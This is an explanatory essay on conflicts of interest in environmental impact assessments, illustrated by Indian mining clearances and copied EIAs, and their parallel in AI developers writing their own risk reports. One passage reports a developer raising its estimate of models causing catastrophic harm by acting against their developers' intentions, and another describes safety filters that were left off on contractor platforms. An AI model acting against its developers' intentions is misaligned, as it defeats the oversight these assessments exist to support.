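# Conflicts of interest when AI developers write their own risk assessments

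## How environmental and AI risk assessments are written and used

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of the harm a proposed project is likely to do to its surroundings. A public authority reads it before deciding whether the project may go ahead. According to *Strengthening the independence of environmental protection agencies* (Zakaria, 2024), a briefing for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, the practice goes back to the United States of the late 1960s, and most countries now have some form of it. In some countries, such as India, the company or agency that wants to build (the proponent) pays for the study.

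AI companies have a similar arrangement. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, tests its own models for dangerous abilities, writes up the results and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It has a conflict of interest because it has a duty to judge the risk impartially but also makes its money from the models. The conflict exists even if its judgment is sound. Environmental regulators have dealt with the same problem for half a century, so their record is useful to anyone deciding how far to trust an AI company's account of its own product.

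An EIA usually involves screening (deciding whether a project needs one), scoping (deciding which effects the EIA must cover), the assessment itself, measures to reduce the harm, and monitoring. Countries divide this work differently. In Kenya, as Zakaria describes it, either the environment authority's own staff or experts on its register carry out the assessment. The British agency mainly reviews what developers submit, while Australian agencies run their own studies to check developers' submissions. India relies on consultants hired by the developer.

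### A coal mine in Odisha

In June 2021 the mining and metals company Vedanta won the Kuraloi-A North coal block, in the eastern Indian state of Odisha, at auction. It planned an open pit producing 8 million tonnes of coal a year. The 966-hectare lease includes land from six villages, several schools, 213 hectares of forest and a stream, the Lilari Nallah, which Vedanta would have to reroute. A mine like this needs environmental clearance, which the Indian government grants on the basis of the project's environmental impact assessment (EIA). The clearance letter from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, *Kuraloi-A North Coal Block Opencast Coal mine* (2025), gives the history of the application.

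Vedanta first asked the ministry for terms of reference, the official list of what the EIA must cover. It applied in September 2022 and received them by late October.

*Out of Control*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch study of Indian mining, reports that mining companies must hire a consultant to write their environmental impact assessments (EIAs), and that no government body carries out a comparable assessment of its own. The company proposing a mine therefore chooses and pays whoever assesses it. For example, the title page of the EIA summary for Subhadra, a coal mine in Odisha, lists Mahanadi Coalfields Limited as the applicant and Vardan Environet as the environment consultant. It also gives Vardan Environet's accreditation number, which shows that the firm is officially recognized as qualified to write assessments.

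An EIA records present conditions, predicts what the project will add to them, and lists remedies with their cost. At Kuraloi, the baseline measurements cover air and noise at ten places each, groundwater at nine and surface water at eight. The EIA predicts that the project will add 8.72 micrograms of coarse dust per cubic metre inside the lease, falling to 0.1 about a hundred metres to the north. The remedies require 236 million rupees of capital spending, a little over 1% of the project's 20-billion-rupee cost.

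A district magistrate and an official of the state pollution control board chaired the public hearing on 1 August 2023, which drew 336 people and 38 written submissions. People raised air and water pollution, compensation for land, jobs and the diversion of the stream. Vedanta responded with a budget of 80 million rupees for health, training, schools and village works. The Indian news site NewsClick described a much less orderly hearing and reported a critic's allegation that nearly 90% of those present came from outside the three village councils the mine would affect. Days before the hearing, activists had complained to the pollution board that the EIA was incomplete.

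For hearings of this kind, the board posts a summary of the EIA, which leaves out much of the detail. The summary for a different mine in the state, Vedanta Limited's *Sijimali Bauxite Mine (Auctioned Block)*, gives air pollution as a range across ten monitoring stations, without the individual readings. It also states that computer modelling will be used to predict the mine's effect on air quality, but gives no forecast that someone relying on the summary could object to.

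Vedanta filed its Kuraloi application, with the EIA attached, on 18 August 2023. Eleven days later the Expert Appraisal Committee, a panel that advises the ministry, recommended clearance, provided that Vedanta first obtained preliminary permission to use the forest land. The permission arrived only in May 2025, after the 18-month limit, so the file went back to the committee, which objected that the baseline measurements were more than three years old. Vedanta supplied new measurements, taken from March to May 2025, almost two years after the villagers' hearing. On 30 June the committee repeated its recommendation.

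Such committees work mostly from documents. Human Rights Watch found that they had the power to visit sites but generally lacked the time and money to do so. Satish Aggarwal, of the panel for non-coal mines, told the organisation well over a decade ago that "if the data is false we cannot know unless it is very glaring". When the Kuraloi committee demanded fresh data, the proponent, which had supplied the original data, supplied the new set too.

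The ministry usually follows the committee, and on 29 July 2025 it granted clearance with a long list of conditions, some of which went well beyond what Vedanta had offered. The company had promised to finish a railway siding by March 2029, but the ministry told it to move all its coal by rail by March 2027. Vedanta had budgeted for three continuous air monitors, all in the core zone of the mine, but the ministry required four, two of them in the surrounding buffer zone, with live readings on the company's website. Vedanta must report on its compliance every six months, and it can lose the clearance if it conceals or fabricates data. Opponents had 30 days to appeal to the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court.

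Outright refusals have been rare. The ministry approved 587 new mining projects from 2006 to 2008 and rejected 10, according to government figures cited by Human Rights Watch. State-level committees, rather than Delhi, have long appraised smaller mines. *Centre allows states to clear non-coal mining projects up to 500 hectares* (Choubey, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the central government let them appraise non-coal mines of between 250 and 500 hectares too.

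### A frontier model

Suppose a developer has just finished training a frontier AI model and wants to sell access to it while keeping the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available.

The developer will normally have already published rules on which risks it tests for, what thresholds it uses and what it does when a model reaches one. These rules, called a safety framework, serve roughly the same purpose as the terms of reference at Kuraloi. But the ministry issued Vedanta's terms of reference, while the developer writes its own framework and can change it.

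Staff then test the model. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks worth examining into four groups: deliberate misuse (such as cyberattacks), unintended behaviour, theft of the model or users' data, and social harms (such as addiction to AI). The developer pays for these tests and holds the results.

Outsiders may also test the model if the developer gives them access. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that have examined models before release, and developers fixed some of the safety problems these bodies found. Outside testers with non-public access usually work under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of this work and whether the findings become public.

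The results then go into one or more documents, and the names are easy to confuse.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report how the model was tested and what safeguards it has. It mostly records findings, and it often includes results from outside testers as well as the developer's own.

In a risk report, a developer judges how much risk its models pose and explains why it accepts that risk. If a system card reports that a model completed a certain share of hacking exercises, the developer has to explain in the risk report what that score implies about the chance of a real attack.

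A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The author begins with the overall claim, breaks it into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. A critic can then identify which step fails, which is hard to do with a long document of loosely connected results.

The developer's leadership then decides whether to release the model. No step in this process corresponds to the ministry's letter. Brundage and colleagues point out that these companies are pursuing capability, speed and market position while working out when their own systems are too risky to release.

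Kuraloi's mining plan runs for 23 years, and the clearance can last as long as the mine. An AI developer, by contrast, may change its model or the software around it at any time, even after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. If a developer uses a model only inside the company, outsiders who test its public products will also learn little about the risk.

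### Evaluation, review and audit

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "assessment" loosely, but the differences between them matter. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. Verification is narrower and means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. "Assessment" covers either activity or both.

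In a third-party review, outside experts critique an assessment that someone else wrote. They may see only the document itself. In a third-party audit, an outside body with access to non-public information checks for itself whether a company's claims are true or whether the company followed its rules. An auditor of a frontier developer might inspect the model's internals, read governance records and interview staff.

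At the mine, measuring dust at ten stations is evaluation. Vedanta had an expert design the new course for the Lilari Nallah, and the Indian Institute of Technology in Bhubaneswar reviewed the design. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change ordered a yearly audit of air and water quality by an outside research or technical institute, and Vedanta must carry out the auditor's recommendations.

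By the same definitions, a government institute that tests a model before release is doing a third-party evaluation. It is doing an audit only if it also uses non-public information to check the developer's claims, or to check the developer's conduct against a standard. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. At the lower levels the auditor takes much of what the company provides on trust, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They placed the best practice as of January 2026 at the first level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

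### Who writes and who decides

| | Kuraloi coal mine | Typical frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment? | A hired consultant | The developer's staff |
| Who pays? | The proponent | The developer |
| Who reads it? | The public (often in summary), the expert committee, the ministry | The developer's leadership; outsiders read what the developer publishes or shares |
| Who decides? | The ministry, on the committee's advice | The developer |
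| Who can see the raw evidence? | The consultant and the proponent; officials, if they ask for it or visit | The developer; outside testers, as far as their contracts allow |

In both columns of the table, the party proposing the project or developing the AI model pays for the assessment. Authorship differs, though less than the table suggests. An environmental consultant is at least a separate firm with its own reputation to protect, but it works for the project's proponent. An AI developer's staff have no such separation, although they know the model better than a newcomer would, and system cards do include some outside findings.

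Indian officials may not see the laboratory sheets behind an EIA, but local people can check some of its claims against the site. Anyone living in Banjari, one of the villages inside the mine's lease, knows whether a stream runs through it and can say so at the hearing. The public cannot check a closed AI model this way before its release. Brundage and colleagues note that published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, since details of how a model could help someone build a weapon are themselves dangerous.

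The larger difference is who decides. A project with a weak EIA still needs approval from a committee and a ministry. At Kuraloi, they sent the proponent back for new data and brought its rail deadline forward by two years. No equivalent approval is needed to release a model with a weak system card. This was true when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, and it had changed only slightly by December, when Reuters reported that six companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The agreement is voluntary, and a company that hires an auditor still decides for itself whether to release a model.

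## What a conflict of interest is and how it can distort an assessment

A court first used the phrase "conflict of interest" in roughly its modern sense in 1949, according to Davis and Johnston (2009) in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, and no ordinary English dictionary seems to have listed it before 1971. Philosophers still disagree about how to define it. Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, calls a clear definition elusive and proposes one based on the threat to good judgment.

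In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, an expert committee defined a conflict of interest in medicine as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is what the professional is there to serve, such as the patient's health for a doctor or an accurate account of the danger for someone writing a risk assessment. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. There is usually nothing wrong with wanting these things, as long as they do not outweigh the primary interest. Most policies focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition, and the committee did not think money was necessarily more corrupting than other secondary interests.

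On this definition, saying that a mining consultant or an AI company's safety team has a conflict of interest describes their position and doesn't accuse them of anything. People who hear an accusation often reply that they would never let money sway them, or that critics should judge the work itself. The committee answered that outsiders usually cannot discover motives, and that many of the people a decision affects cannot judge whether it is sound, while those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Davis and Johnston describe a sensible attitude in the legal profession, which accepts that lawyers run into conflicts all the time and blames them only for taking the client without dealing with the problem.

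A conflict of interest is different from a conflict between two duties. A doctor whose patient has a contagious disease owes the patient confidentiality and owes other people a warning, and neither duty clearly outweighs the other. An AI developer that leaves the details of a bioweapons test out of its system card may face a similar dilemma between openness and safety. If the omission also hides an embarrassing result, the developer has a conflict of interest as well.

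### Bias, fraud, incompetence and regulatory capture

Bias means that someone's judgment actually favors one side, and a person can be biased with nothing to gain. Lawyers often use the word more broadly. *Bias in Environmental Agency Decision Making* (Kuehn, 2015) treats conflict of interest as one of six kinds of bias, along with others such as personal animus and prejudging the facts. In one case it discusses, a county board member told a newspaper before a landfill hearing that local residents "have had enough of landfills". The court did not consider this prejudgment, but if it had, the member would have been biased without any apparent conflict of interest.

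In a death-penalty case, a Pennsylvania judge named Castille took part in a ruling against a prisoner, Williams, after earlier acting as a prosecutor in the same case. According to the Federalist Society's *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, the US Supreme Court found "an unacceptable risk of actual bias" because Castille might be "psychologically wedded" to his old position. The Court granted Williams relief without requiring proof that Castille's judgment had been biased, and even though his vote had not decided the outcome. The Court spoke of bias, but it identified a conflict of interest, because Castille had a duty to judge impartially and a personal stake in having been right the first time.

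Fraud requires knowing deception, which is sometimes easy to identify. The American refuse company Waste Management overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and regulators found that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had conspired to hide the accurate figures. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes a slower process that is harder to classify. In the first year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. The next year, the client goes just past the edge, and the auditor ignores it because objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was lax. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are covering up the violations together, which is fraud. The first year's decision was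 not fraud, and it is hard to say exactly when the fraud began. The sequence is a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve the energy company Enron's accounts, not a documented history.

Unlike incompetence, a conflict of interest pushes errors towards whatever suits the author or the client. The two are harder to tell apart when a firm is saving money on the work. For *The commercial determinants of social impact assessment in the global mining industry*, Bainton and Kung (2026) interviewed about 45 practitioners who study how mines affect nearby communities. One recalled writing a proposal as a junior by copying most of an old one, because a senior colleague had once approved the text: "I didn't know what I was doing!" The junior lacked experience, but consulting firms give this work to juniors because clients do not pay for proposals and junior time costs less, so the firm was putting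 its own savings ahead of a sound study design.

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to police. Unlike the conflicts of interest of consultants and auditors, who write or check an assessment, capture affects the officials who read it and make the decision. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore oil drilling in the United States until the Deepwater Horizon spill, shows how capture and conflicts of interest can overlap. Its staff accepted gifts from oil companies, many of which employed the staff's relatives and friends. Kuehn reports that the agency called the companies "clients" and commonly waived environmental reviews. The gifts gave individual officials a conflict of interest, and the agency itself had one because it both regulated drilling and collected revenue from it. The government later separated those jobs. An agency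 can become just as compliant without gifts. Bainton and Kung describe regulators who accept companies' studies at face value because they lack the money, expertise or political backing to challenge them.

### How the proponent's interest gets into the text

A company that proposes a project can first influence its assessment when choosing who will write it. Bainton and Kung heard of experienced consultants whom mining companies had blacklisted as too critical or "not willing to toe the company line". Selecting consultants this way lets a company influence the findings without having to ask anyone to change them.

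The fee can also distort an assessment. One consultant described guessing what price would win the contract and then designing the study to match it. A lower price tends to mean less fieldwork and more junior staff, and so a smaller chance of finding a problem. Auditors have a related habit called low-balling, where they underprice an audit to start a relationship they hope will become profitable later.

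A client can influence an author who hopes for later work, even long after they have settled the fee. Moore and colleagues point out in a 2006 article that clients are more likely to switch auditors after a critical report. Auditors also frequently take jobs with the companies they audit. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 70% of their profits from services other than auditing. In mining, consultants sometimes conceal sensitive findings that might lose them future contracts. It is less certain how much all this harms audit quality. Moore and colleagues concede that the evidence on hiring and firing is only indirect, and studies of consulting fees have produced conflicting results.

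A proponent can also narrow what an assessment covers. Mining companies write the terms of reference for the social studies they commission and sometimes put certain places or people off-limits to fieldworkers for political or security reasons. The regulator normally sees nothing until the report is finished. Such a report can omit the most serious harm even if every statement in it is accurate. AI developers have similar control over what they examine. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the core threats in its August 2026 risk report.

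Company managers often "soften the language" of a draft social assessment before anyone outside sees it, especially when they need it for a project approval. Recommendations can particularly worry managers because a lender may turn them into loan conditions, and one industry insider called them "nooses around the company". Assessments can also present their findings inconsistently. *Evaluating Pro-Project Bias in EIA* (Jones, Garratt and Barker) examined an environmental statement for a Trump Organisation golf development in which one chapter predicted a net reduction in biodiversity, while another judged the effect on the diversity of wildlife to be positive.

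Jones and colleagues also surveyed 35 people who work on EIAs, 23 of them consultants. They found that practitioners were under pressure, but most did not regard bias towards the project as a major problem. They may have been right, but people are not very good at seeing this kind of bias in themselves.

### Sincere self-deception

Max Bazerman, a business professor at Harvard, has argued since the 1990s that most bad audits are the work of honest people. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he and two co-authors pointed out that companies hire, pay and can fire their own auditors. They argued that people in this position cannot judge impartially even when they try.

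Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether a conflict of interest biases auditors' judgment. They gave 139 auditors from one of the four biggest American accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for the second. The gap is modest, and a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, showed no statistically significant difference. But the groups' instructions differed only in a line about an imaginary employer. The participants were also on their guard, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form mentioned auditor bias.

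A second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller negotiated over a fictional company and an agent advised each. The agents then privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth, with a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of a valuation by impartial experts, which was $14 million. Despite this incentive to be accurate, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. When asked how much their role had shifted their estimates, sellers' agents said it had raised them by about $0.9 million, but they were $3.6 million above the experts. Buyers' agents said it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million, but they were $4.2 million below.

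Some agents received a flat $9 regardless of the outcome, some shared in their client's result, and some depended on the client for further business. The differences in pay had no significant effect on the private valuations, and even the agents on a flat fee favoured their own side. This suggests that changing how assessors are paid will not be enough to prevent bias while they still think of the proponent as their client. But the participants were mostly young amateurs playing for a few dollars, so the result is weak evidence of how a professional would respond to losing a large account.

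In response to this research, a critic named Nelson argued for trusting the accounting profession and collecting more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. Someone could agree with Nelson that the data are limited and still think that waiting would be the worse mistake.

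### When does shading a report pay?

An assessor whose honest finding is adverse may consciously consider shading it, that is, making it look better than the evidence allows. Let r_f be the chance that the client rehires the assessor after a favourable report, and r_h the chance after an honest adverse one. Let V be the value of the future work, q the chance that someone detects the shading, and D the penalty if they do.

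An honest report is worth r_h × V on average. A shaded one is worth r_f × V, less an expected penalty of q × D. Shading therefore pays when

(r_f − r_h)V > qD

Suppose, for illustration, that r_f is 0.9, r_h is 0.4, the future work is worth $500,000 and the penalty is $2,000,000. Shading then raises the assessor's expected income from future work by (0.9 − 0.4) × $500,000, or $250,000. If the chance of detection is 2%, the expected penalty is only $40,000, so shading is profitable on average. At 20%, the expected penalty is $400,000, so shading loses money on average. The break-even point is 12.5%. A government that could not raise detection above 2% would need a penalty of more than $12.5 million, 25 times the value of the future work, and a small consultancy would probably go bankrupt before paying it.

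It may be easier to remove an auditor's gain from a false report than to raise the expected penalty for one. If the client has no say in who gets the next job, a false report doesn't improve the auditor's chance of being hired again, so even a slight risk of detection should be enough to deter it. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat combined this change with several others and produced more truthful reports.

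The model leaves out conscience, which makes people look worse than they are. It also leaves out delay, since an honest auditor loses income and standing at once, while a dishonest one faces an unknown chance of exposure years later. Moore and colleagues argued in 2006 that people tend to choose a gamble over a certain loss, even when they could lose more by gambling. V also differs between people in the same firm. A large firm can survive the loss of one client, but the partner who handles that client may be hurt much more by it.

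The model does not describe people who deceive themselves. Someone who sincerely believes a slanted report sees nothing to detect, so they do not worry about q or D. Threats will have little effect on them. Changing whom they work for might do more, since merely imagining an employer shifted the auditors' answers.

### An author on the developer's payroll

The people who write an AI developer's risk report receive a salary from the developer, often own shares in it, and have colleagues who are waiting for the release, though they do not depend on winning the next contract.

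The shares can be worth a great deal. Fortune (2026) reports that after OpenAI's restructuring, its nonprofit foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. In December 2024, Goldman (2024) reported that roughly 400 current and former OpenAI employees were about to make millions of dollars each by selling shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank.

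For an employee the condition becomes

(k_f − k_h)W + S + T > qD

Here k_f is the author's chance of staying in good standing at the company after a favourable report, k_h is the chance after an adverse one, and W is the value of that standing. S is how much value the author's shares would lose if the release were delayed. T is what the author would personally lose if the release date were missed, such as a bonus. D now includes the fall in the value of the author's shares if the shading is discovered.

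Suppose, again with invented numbers, that k_f is 0.95, k_h is 0.85 and W is $600,000, so (k_f − k_h)W is $60,000. The author holds $3 million in shares, and a delay would reduce their value by 2%, or another $60,000. Missing the date would cost the author a further $20,000, so the total gain from shading the assessment is $140,000. If exposure would cost the author $400,000 in future earnings and a fifth of the value of the shares ($600,000), D is $1 million. At a 2% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $20,000, so shading pays. It stops paying at 14%, when the expected penalty equals the gain.

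Unlike the consultant, the employee owns shares in the company, and would still own them if a guarantee against dismissal brought k_f and k_h together. Defenders of employee share ownership say that it ties staff to the company's long-term fate, and the fall in share value after exposure does give the author some reason to care about it. That reason is weaker for someone who can sell first, as the OpenAI staff could. The sums also hold only if an adverse report would delay the release. If management would go ahead regardless, S and T fall to zero and the author has much less reason to shade the report, though the report would not protect anyone either.

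### The argument against trusting developers' own assessments

The argument has four premises:

1. The author gains from one answer.
2. The author has discretion in reaching it.
3. Outsiders find the assessment hard to check.
4. Authors rarely suffer for slanting it.

A developer's favourable assessment might be correct, but it is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable, because a developer with a dangerous model could well have published much the same thing.

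Developers also have reasons not to understate risk, since they stand to lose if a model causes a disaster and their staff would live with the consequences like everyone else. They do sometimes resist the incentive to reassure. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It said that its own arguments probably still supported "very low", as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Senior staff had argued on both sides. However, a conclusion that blocked a release would have been a much harder test, because moving to "low" did not commit the company to stopping anything.

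Safety frameworks are supposed to limit a developer's discretion by setting thresholds in advance, but the developer can rewrite those thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. The new version covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and Anthropic judged that its models fell short of this, although they might give such people significant help. A fair defence of such changes is that companies would write only weak rules if they could never relax them. thezvi accepts this and credits Anthropic and OpenAI with mostly good release decisions, but now expects any leading developer that crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless to alter the threshold. thezvi also warns that people rushing towards a release are likely to rationalise.

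Outsiders have shown that they can check a developer's risk assessment. The research organisation METR received non-public material from Anthropic and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that one section of the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is a counterexample to the third premise, but METR could do the review only because Anthropic gave it access. For the August report, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an external review, did not request one. Anthropic instead gave one of its own Claude models access to internal messages and code and had it critique the draft. The model's review opened by disclosing that a Claude model was assessing claims about Claude models. It also objected that Anthropic had blacked out an important incident in full, which no reader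 of the public version could have discovered alone.

Punishment can be severe enough to destroy a firm, as it did Arthur Andersen. But Andersen had helped Waste Management hide its accounts before the Enron scandal, and it stayed in business until then. Moore and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the courts act late and only in the most egregious cases. The more serious objection to the fourth premise is that tougher penalties might backfire. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's failures comes from Anthropic, which thezvi praises for revealing things it did not have to. A company that expected a fine for every admission would admit less. Penalties would therefore have to fall on concealment rather than on mistakes, which requires someone who can detect concealment.

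### The case for letting developers write

Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the legal maxim that no one should be judge in their own case a misleading half-truth, because public law often makes officials the judges of their own powers, sometimes for good reason. Impartiality is valuable, but a developer can offer several other valuable things that an outsider cannot.

One advantage a developer has in assessing its own models is that it knows more about them than outsiders do. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. Around 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so an outside tester using the public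 product would have had no way to notice. Anthropic searched the transcripts, found no clearly concerning misuse, published a full account of the episode and corrected its February risk verdict from "very low" to "low". An outsider would have had to know where to look, but Anthropic, which had all the access it could want, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk when it wrote the February report.

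Developers can give access to employees more easily than to outside assessors. Some of the evidence concerns weapons, customers or the model's security, and each additional reader could leak it. Employees can also start work while a model is still in training, without first negotiating a contract. Speed matters when findings can go out of date within weeks, and even Anthropic's own August report only covered events up to a month before publication.

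Responsibility may be the best reason for developers to write their own assessments. If a consultant writes the assessment and it turns out to be wrong, the developer can blame the consultant, but a developer that writes its own has to put its name to the claims. The 2006 article by Moore and colleagues cites psychological research in which people indulged their biases less when they had to make a proposal themselves than when they only had to approve or reject someone else's. The 2010 experiment did not support this, since auditors who had to work out their own answer before looking at the client's were no stricter than the rest. If the earlier research is right, it also counts against using outside reviewers only to approve what the developer has written.

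## Copied and slanted environmental assessments

A consultant on a fixed fee can save money by skipping the fieldwork and please the client by making the findings milder than the evidence supports. India has several clear examples of skipped fieldwork, because anyone can check for copied text. Slanted findings are harder to prove, since an assessor who plays down a risk can usually call it professional judgement.

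### Spruce forests in Ratnagiri

On 29 December 2006 India's environment ministry cleared a 100-hectare bauxite mine that Ashapura Minechem planned in Ratnagiri district, in the western state of Maharashtra. According to the mine's environmental impact assessment, the birds near the site lived mainly in spruce and mixed spruce-birch forests. Such forests grow in places like Russia, Norway and Alaska, not in Maharashtra.

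*Are the Govt green clearances Farce?*, an investigation by the newspaper Mint, reported that large parts of the EIA matched a 2004 assessment for a bauxite mine in Russia's Komi Republic. In the August after the clearance, a New Delhi non-profit called the Legal Initiative for Forest and Environment requested the EIA under the Right to Information Act, which Indians had been able to use only since 2005 (De Silva, 2008, *Cut and Paste Fraud Suspected in Indian EIA*). The non-profit sent the document to E-Law, a network of environmental lawyers, which found the match. Both assessments gave the same rainfall, the same densities of birds and mammals, and the same summer peak in the local river's mineral content, 452.95 milligrams per litre. The Russian assessment's author told Mint that someone had clearly cut and pasted his work.

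The Indian consultant replied that EIAs have the same structure all over the world. He insisted that the vegetation details came from a site inspection, though he could not recall its date. Ashapura had filed a completely different EIA in July 2006, five months before the clearance, but the ministry maintained that it had relied only on the original.

By then the original had also been the basis for a public hearing in the village and for a Delhi High Court ruling in the company's favour. The ministry admitted that it had not independently checked the facts. Its expert committees could face 50 or more projects at a monthly meeting, which would leave less than 20 minutes for each even if the meeting ran for two full days.

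### Other copied reports

Jebaraj (2011) reported in The Hindu's *‘Cut and paste' EIA consultant banned* that the ministry's own committee had caught five mining projects in different villages of Rajasthan submitting air quality data that were identical at some stations. All five had hired R.K. Consultants of Jodhpur, which explained that the mistake had "crept in" through cutting and pasting. The committee rejected all five applications and banned the firm for three years. It was better placed to notice the copying than the officials who cleared the Ratnagiri mine, because it had received both the original and the copies.

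Even well-known firms can produce poor assessments. Ernst & Young's Indian firm withdrew its EIA for a hydroelectric project in Karnataka, which included two dams near a wildlife reserve and a bird sanctuary. Newspapers had alleged that the EIA was rushed and plagiarised from a report on another project more than 140 kilometres away. According to Water Power Magazine, the firm admitted that the report was substandard and blamed a senior engineer in Bangalore who had bypassed its internal review. This admission does not confirm the plagiarism.

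On 5 October 2011 the ministry warned companies that it would reject any project whose EIA contained material copied from another. The company would have to start again, including the public hearing, and would lose any clearance it had received. Every company also had to sign an undertaking that it owned the contents of its EIA. In December the environment minister confirmed to Parliament that the ministry knew of instances of copying (Lok Sabha, *Norms for Environmental Clearances*, 2011). A campaigner quoted in Down To Earth's *Environment ministry seeks to curb shoddy EIA reports* thought the order contained nothing new.

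According to the newspaper DNA (2011), the ministry put the burden on companies because it thought that comparing one EIA with another might be "time consuming" for its staff and committees. The order therefore raised the penalty for copying but did not make copying more likely to be noticed.

Counterview (2014) reported a later case of copying. In a draft EIA for an expressway at Vadodara, in Gujarat, the authors promised better farming to backward areas of Uttar Pradesh, a different state. They had apparently reused a report on the Ganga Expressway and forgotten to change the name.

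In 2017 the government cleared the redevelopment of Nauroji Nagar, a neighbourhood in Delhi, based on an environmental impact assessment (EIA) that used water samples from lakes and rivers in Tamil Nadu, at the other end of the country. The consultant had already used the samples in an EIA for a Tamil Nadu minerals company. A table of local birds listed "cow, cat, mouse, dog". After a public row over plans to fell thousands of trees, activists and researchers found the copying, and The Hindu verified the documents.

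A more recent case is the Tarali project, a pumped-storage power scheme that Adani Green Energy is developing in Maharashtra. Indie Journal's *Impact report for an Adani project raises eyebrows with ‘copy-paste’ content* reports that in March 2024, before the public hearing, activists read the EIA summary and found that it listed the scheme's water source as the Pendekallu reservoir, which is in Andhra Pradesh. The summary also included a river from the wrong state. An official of the consultancy, RS Envirolink, accepted that some names did not belong but called them "typos" in a draft that the firm would correct.

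The summary also contradicted itself about forest land, an error that may matter more because using such land requires the separate permission that held up the Kuraloi mine. According to one sentence, the project would use no forest land, but according to another in the same section, the whole area under the upper reservoir is in a forest. The activists asked the authorities to postpone the hearing, but it went ahead on the basis of the flawed summary. The state pollution control board said it had no power to reschedule.

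China had a similar scandal in March 2020 over a plan to dredge a channel for cruise boats in Shenzhen Bay. The city put the EIA online for comment, and readers noticed repeated references to Zhanjiang, a port about 500 kilometres away. Xie reported in *Red faces over copycat green report on China dredging project* that the South China Sea Institute of Oceanology, which wrote the EIA, apologised for the copying. Shenzhen's transport bureau ordered a new assessment.

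### What copying proves

Copied prose in an EIA proves much less than a copied measurement, which proves that the number did not come from the site. Shenzhen Daily's *Report of SZ Bay project exposes loophole* (2020) gives the institute's defence that its team had surveyed the bay, collected ecological data and run simulations, and had used the Zhanjiang report only as a template for the qualitative analysis. This may well be true. It is a much better defence than the Ratnagiri consultant's, because the figures in that EIA matched those for a river on another continent to two decimal places.

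Approval of a copied EIA is also strong evidence that the people who approved it did not read it closely. A careful reader could question a spruce forest in Maharashtra or a cow in a table of birds without laboratory tests. The Rajasthan committee did read closely, and in Shenzhen the public caught the problem before it did any harm.

None of this proves that anyone slanted the findings. The river at Ratnagiri may have been cleaner or dirtier than the Russian one, and an honest survey might have supported the mine. Copying saves the consultant the same work whatever the true data would have been.

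Copying can still slant an assessment, because a consultant who needs a template will probably pick a report that got its project approved, and may copy its reassuring conclusion along with the text. In *The Shenzhen Bay dredging scandal and ecological redlines*, Wang points out that the institute's EIA marked 11 protected areas that the dredging would cross, yet predicted "little" or "next to no impact" on the protected marine zones. The transport authorities denied that the first phase lay inside such a zone. The published text doesn't show whether the institute's conclusion came from the template, its own simulations or a wish to please the client.

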